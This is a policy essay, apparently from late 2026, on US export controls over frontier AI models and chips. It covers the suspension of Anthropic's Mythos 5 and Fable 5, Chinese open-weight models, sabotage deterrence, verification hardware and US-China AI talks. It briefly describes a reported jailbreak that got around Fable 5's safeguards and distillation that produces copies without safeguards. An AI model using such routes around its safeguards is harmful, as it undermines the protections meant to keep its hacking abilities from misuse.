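Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving its Mythos or Fable models to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

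Anthropic received a US government letter at 5:21 p.m. directing it to suspend access to Fable 5. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide that night. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

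On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

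The reasons for the order remain disputed. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards) and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another explanation, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

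An order based on nationality fits neither reason well. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. If the worry was Chinese copying, the order added little, because Anthropic already refused Chinese customers and the copiers used false identities. Only the complete shutdown, which also cut off everyone else, would have kept them out.

### Can export law cover a service?

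Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, calls the result unprecedented. The government had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it used a power aimed at a few countries to require licences for the entire world.

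BIS had also said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. When BIS restricted rented chips in November 2026, it could at least cite hardware that had been shipped, whereas in June the models stayed on the company's servers and only answers crossed the border. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

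Hoefer thinks the more important question is when a model becomes dangerous enough to control. The government could control only models that let an adversary do something it could not already do with other models. That would keep controls rare, but officials might lack the expertise to judge and could act too late, because an ability can't be taken back once it has spread. Alternatively, the government could control any model with a sensitive ability, which is easier to administer but would cover nearly every frontier model.

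The order cut off allied users for 18 days without warning. The partial easing favoured Americans, so for at least four days an American power company could use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in its systems while a similar company in Britain or Japan apparently could not. Read literally, the first letter also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. A lead is supposed to give defenders time to prepare, and many of the systems that need defending are in allied countries.

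The episode also gives foreign customers a reason to prefer models that the US government cannot block them from using, and most of the best of these are Chinese.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Open-weight release is partly a way around the chip shortage, because hosting companies such as Fireworks supply the hardware to run the model. The model gains users its developer could not have served, and customers who do not trust a Chinese company with their data can run it privately. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* reports that many American companies use Chinese open models because they perform similarly to American ones for much less money.

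These motives could change. Other companies may follow Alibaba in keeping their strongest models closed once they have enough chips or want to charge more.

Publishing weights ends the period in which only a few companies control a given ability, though it does not by itself bring China closer to the American frontier. Distillation can shorten that period when a Chinese developer trains a model on the answers of an American model that has safeguards, then publishes the new model's weights without the same safeguards. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a late-September warning from Anthropic that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. If that is right, limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners from April gave defenders less than six months before anyone could download a similar model.

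### Should Washington restrict Chinese open models?

American officials have considered restrictions several times. In 2025 they discussed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security failures, but dropped these ideas because some officials feared slowing American innovation. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

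Kimi K3 revived the debate a month later. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that the White House's options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with makers of Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, pushed for restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against them, arguing that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. A former Commerce Department official called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money. The administration backed down, and by mid-October it had not added any Chinese open-model developer to the Entity List for distillation.

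The case for restrictions depends on what they are meant to prevent. Barring government agencies and power companies from using Chinese models could protect them from hidden flaws, and a ban on hosting would send business to American developers. Neither measure would do much to prevent misuse. Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce, and a criminal who already has a copy would ignore it.

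Putting a developer on the Entity List could make it harder for the company to buy American technology and train its next model, but would not remove the models it has already published. China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the distillation claims to hold back China's AI industry.

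## Do the controls make conflict or an agreement with China more likely?

Chip controls could make AI safer and still leave the world in more danger if they made war between the United States and China more likely. They could also do more good than a US lead alone would, if they helped the two countries agree on limits that neither would accept by itself. There is little evidence on either possibility, because many things affect relations between the two countries and the broad controls are only four years old.

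### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one country takes a step to protect itself, its rival sees that step as a threat, and the rival's response leaves both less secure. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI closely fits the second condition, because from outside, a data centre testing a model for dangerous flaws looks the same as one training a model for the armed forces.

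Chip controls are also harder to present as defensive than a bunker or a radar station, because they work by depriving the rival of something. BIS has justified them mainly on military grounds since 2022, so Chinese planners can reasonably see them as part of a military contest. In the race models, that perception would raise enmity.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, describes several ways a race could lead to war. Governments cannot measure AI capability as easily as they can count planes and missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Secret hacking makes this worse, because a country may not know that an enemy has already broken into its systems. A country that is losing ground might also let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system. Several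 governments have recently promised to keep humans in charge, but those promises might not hold in every nuclear state.

If chip controls push China further behind, they could give it more reason to automate in this way. But they should also slow the development of China's military AI, and a wide, visible gap makes it less likely that both sides would expect to win. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what Chinese leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. If he is right, fear of a disarming strike would be mistaken, but it could still make a government quick to use force in a crisis.

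American rhetoric probably adds to the problem. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The United States could drop this language without lifting the controls.

### Retaliation through minerals

China has so far responded with economic measures. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip restrictions. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so American buyers had few other suppliers.

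China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many other products, had a different trigger. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Beijing restricted seven of them in April 2025, as trade tensions rose over Trump's tariffs. It broadened the restrictions that October, ten days after BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it.

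China's mineral controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October 2025, the United States cut some tariffs and suspended its new blacklist rule for a year, and China suspended many of its own restrictions. Chips had already entered the bargaining that summer, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the return of Nvidia's H20 to the Chinese market was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets.

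Chinese retaliation weakens the safety argument for the controls because it makes them more expensive to maintain and gives Washington reasons to loosen them that are unrelated to how dangerous AI is. A government that plans to use its lead to improve safety can't be sure it won't first give up part of that lead in exchange for rare-earth magnets.

However, the episode is weak evidence that chip controls make war more likely. Tariffs explain much of the 2025 dispute, and it ended in a truce. Both governments may also have learned that each can hurt the other badly, which is a reason for caution. China has since kept most of its restrictions on hold, though its ban on exports to American military users remains in force, according to VOA.

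### Taiwan

The most serious way that chip controls could contribute to a war is by reducing what China would lose if it attacked Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. A Chinese invasion or blockade would probably halt TSMC's factories. That would cut off Chinese companies' supply too if they depended on those factories as much as American companies do, but the controls have removed much of that dependence.

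Losing TSMC could reduce the supply of American AI chips far more than the supply of Chinese ones. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and all Chinese designers together to make about 1.1 million, mostly in Chinese factories. If TSMC stopped production, China could go from making about a twentieth of Nvidia's output to being one of the few countries still making AI chips in quantity. American companies would keep the chips they already had. But a leading chip is typically used to train frontier models for only about four years after its release, so their advantage would shrink unless factories elsewhere replaced TSMC.

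People who doubt that chips would influence a decision about Taiwan point out that Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, for reasons of nationalism and military geography. A war would also have enormous costs unrelated to AI. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that it would cut China's economic output by 16.7 percent in the first year, or roughly $3 trillion. The Nvidia graphics cards that three Chinese companies ordered in October 2026 had a list price of about $35 billion, just over 1 percent of that loss. TSMC also makes ordinary chips for Chinese phones and cars, which the AI controls mostly don't restrict. On this view, denying China AI chips removes only a small part of its reason to avoid a war.

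But if Chinese leaders think AI will decide who dominates the world, the chips matter more than their market price suggests. Stopping American chip production could then seem worth a large economic loss, especially if China had no other way to catch up. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would give the winner decisive power should worry more about Taiwan than someone who expects AI to resemble earlier technologies. Aschenbrenner's argument for a US lead depends on the same assumption as the Taiwan argument against chip controls.

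Some critics compare the controls to the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, which preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor by a few months, but the comparison is only partly apt. Japan could seize oilfields in Southeast Asia and use the oil, whereas China could not simply capture TSMC's factories and run them, because they depend on Dutch machines and foreign materials. China might still gain from denying the chips to others.

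I know of no way to put a reliable probability on any of this.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could dominate it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

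*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state threatened by a rival's AI project could start by spying on it and then covertly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, the state could hack the data centres' power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the buildings. Because each government knows that the other could do this, neither should make an open bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, which they expect would provoke sabotage.

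*Superintelligence Strategy* still favours chip controls, but for different reasons from Amodei's. It recommends that governments treat advanced chips somewhat like the ingredients of nuclear weapons, knowing where each one is and keeping them from terrorists and rogue states. The United States and China share an interest in this despite their rivalry. The paper also recommends making more chips in the United States, partly because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply.

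This proposal conflicts with using the controls to build a commanding lead over China. Suppose a country expects to lose 100 units of whatever it values if its rival achieves dominance. Sabotage is worthwhile when

chance of rival dominance × chance that sabotage prevents it × 100 > cost of sabotage.

Suppose a country values preventing a rival's dominance at 100. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of dominance and sabotage would work half the time, the expected gain from sabotage is 10. If the expected harm to the country, including from retaliation, is 15, it holds back. If a wider lead raises the rival's chance of dominance to 40 percent, the expected gain becomes 20 and the country attacks. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect follows from MAIM, under which a country is expected to prevent a rival from gaining a lead large enough to look decisive.

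Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) mostly doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a state could see a rival's progress clearly enough, or do enough lasting damage. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, based on intelligence about a rival's research, at a point neither side has defined. A mistake could start a war, which the threat is meant to prevent.

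Sabotage also does less lasting damage to software than to a factory, because bombing a data centre destroys the chips but not the copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few.

Defenders of MAIM can answer that sabotage need not stop a rival permanently. A delay of a few months might be enough to persuade the rival to negotiate, and large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. This answer is reasonable while frontier training needs huge sites, but it becomes weaker as developers improve their security, because the measures that would stop China from stealing weights would also make it harder for China to monitor or interfere with American projects.

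### How controls could help an agreement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out three steps towards slower development: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The breathing room he expects from a wide lead could let democracies start slowing down before reaching a deal. The lead also leaves time to respond if the other side cheats, as Gan's model shows.

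Controls may simplify the negotiations as well. If few countries can obtain enough chips for frontier training, an agreement has to bind only a few governments and companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He also compares the AI chip supply chain favourably with that for nuclear technology, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of dual-use equipment covered by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59.

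Belfield proposes to turn the controls into part of an international bargain, which he calls a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would certify that a country properly regulates its frontier developers. Certified countries could import advanced chips, and others could not. He would build it up in stages:

1. Manufacturers give every advanced chip a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it.
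2. Inspectors follow chips from owner to owner and audit some of them at random.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips themselves.
4. The agreement reinforces the international agency's wider monitoring of AI development.

Belfield models his proposals on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and expects the whole process to take years or decades. He says the proposals would make much less sense if frontier AI no longer needed large concentrations of chips, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread across many sites.

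Today's controls contain only half of this bargain, because they deny chips to China without specifying what it could do about AI safety to get them. A Chinese developer with excellent safeguards faces the same presumption of denial for a Blackwell chip as one with none. The conditions for buying H200s cover performance limits, sales volumes and military users, but not how safely the buyer develops its models.

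### How controls could get in the way

A concession is worth something to Beijing only if Beijing expects to receive it. Suppose China values access to advanced chips at 10 and the restraint it would have to accept costs it 4. It should agree if

10 × probability that the United States keeps its word > 4,

or if that probability is above 40 percent. The controls make access valuable in the first place, since nobody pays for what they can buy freely. But abrupt changes in the controls, like the halt and return of H20 sales in 2025, lower the probability that China assigns to American promises. As Chinese companies make better chips of their own, the value of access will also fall from 10, so this kind of leverage does not last for ever.

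Congress may further reduce the president's freedom to offer chips in a negotiation by banning Blackwell sales by law. Supporters of the ban could reply that a law would make the American position steadier, and that a president who is free to trade chips for safety commitments could also trade them for soybean purchases. Both points are correct, and how much the lost flexibility matters depends on whether any president would have used it for safety.

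Distrust can also come from the way Americans talk about AI. Rendall and colleagues write that belief in a US-China "AI race" has already taken hold in the United States, citing *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026), which studies technology companies as power brokers in that race. But they doubt that China is yet set on reaching superintelligence first, and they want Washington to prioritize safety work, both alone and with others, instead of provoking a race. If China did join the race, it would presumably be harder to bring into an agreement.

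Perhaps the most practical difficulty is that the controls push Chinese compute out of sight. ChinaTalk's median figures give China 904,000 H100-equivalents of its own design, 452,000 smuggled and 460,000 legally imported, leaving aside the chips it rents abroad. Chinese and smuggled chips therefore make up

(904,000 + 452,000) ÷ 1,816,000 ≈ 75 percent

of the total. An American registry would have reliable records of only the remaining quarter. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may be invisible to the financial and supply-chain records that inspectors would otherwise use, and that new production becomes harder to track as the supply chain spreads out. Chinese factories are still few and large, so inspectors could probably monitor them if Beijing agreed. The United States could not do so by controlling its own companies.

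### What chips could verify

An agreement to slow down would need checks, because each side would gain by cheating if the other kept its word. Chips are a natural place to look for cheating because frontier training needs many of them in one place for months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 possible hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed.

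The table shows some examples. The last row comes from Barnett and the others from Ansari.

| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | Is it ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is using a cloud company's chips | Billing and hardware records | Yes | Misses data centres that serve only their owner |
| Whether a site holds a large cluster | Electricity use and heat | Yes, roughly | Can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing |
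| Whether a job is AI training | Software that recognises patterns of chip activity | Yes, if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
| How much computing a chip has done | A tamper-resistant counter in the chip | No | No working prototype suited to the task |
| Whether a country has deleted a model | No reliable method | No | A copy fits on an ordinary storage drive |

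Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop proper counters, and another 4 years to get them into enough data centres. If they began in January 2027, the counters would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Amodei expects the dangerous period to come by 2030.

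Even accurate methods can produce many false alarms. Classification software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative tests. If inspectors used it on 1,000 large computing jobs, 10 of which broke the agreement, and it was right 95 percent of the time for both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would flag about 9.5 of the forbidden jobs and 49.5 of the permitted ones. Only about one alarm in six would be real. A country that was cheating would also try to disguise its forbidden jobs, which could make the software less accurate. Inspectors would therefore need further evidence before accusing a nuclear power of cheating.

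Better algorithms would gradually make the checks less useful. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 3,700 after three years at the slow rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fast rate. An agreement that lasted more than a few months would probably also have to restrict research, which is far harder to inspect than a building. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that is unusually pessimistic about advanced AI, but his point about falling compute requirements doesn't depend on that view.

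Military sites are another obstacle, because neither government is likely to welcome inspectors into a secret data centre, even one that contains nothing forbidden. Barnett suggests that if monitoring failed altogether, countries could disconnect their chips and let their rivals check that the power was off. This would be convincing, but countries would also lose the ordinary uses of those chips.

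Ansari thinks hardware for verifying a treaty should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no chip can resist a determined state forever. That standard seems sensible, but it still requires chips with the right features, and an American company can add those only to chips it makes. If China buys no American chips, an agreement will have to rely on Chinese chips that Washington trusts or on inspections that need no special hardware. Location checks against smuggling don't solve this, because a chip can be where it should be and still be used to train a forbidden model.

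### The 2026 talks

The United States and China began talking about AI in September 2026, while the controls were in force. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that this first dialogue took place within their trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. According to United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents and to meet again by the end of the year.

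In early November, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the next meeting would cover sharing testing methods and setting up the alert channel. These modest steps are useful and don't require much trust, because neither side has to reveal how its best models work or give up any chips.

On 16 November, shortly before Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on rented chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures.

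The meeting went ahead anyway and was unusually friendly. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Xi broke with decades of protocol to greet Trump at the airport. China said both sides had promised more cooperation on AI. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

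VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems. The same article raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more kinds of operation, but nobody has published a rule or a way to check compliance.

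Trump's position was unclear. In Shenzhen, according to VOA, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but within days he promised guardrails with Xi.

These events are evidence against the claim that tighter chip controls make talks impossible, but they give much less support to the claim that controls produce agreements. Bessent said the human-control agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and that the chip restrictions would stay. As far as the public record shows, Washington did not offer to relax any restrictions in return for a safety commitment, so nobody knows whether China would have accepted such an offer.

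Beijing seems to want relief. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needs "to stop this spiral of additional export controls". She advised Xi's team to negotiate hard with the friendlier members of Trump's administration and hold off on new rare-earth controls, which would wreck the trade truce. On 24 November Beijing extended the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. It did so hours after Trump helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, return as head of Nvidia. China may have been rewarding goodwill, or keeping its best means of retaliation for later.

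United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced any results by early December. Washington has announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The tariff truce expires on 10 January, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami before then. Since the AI dialogue is conducted through the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs could stop it even if both governments wanted to keep discussing safety.
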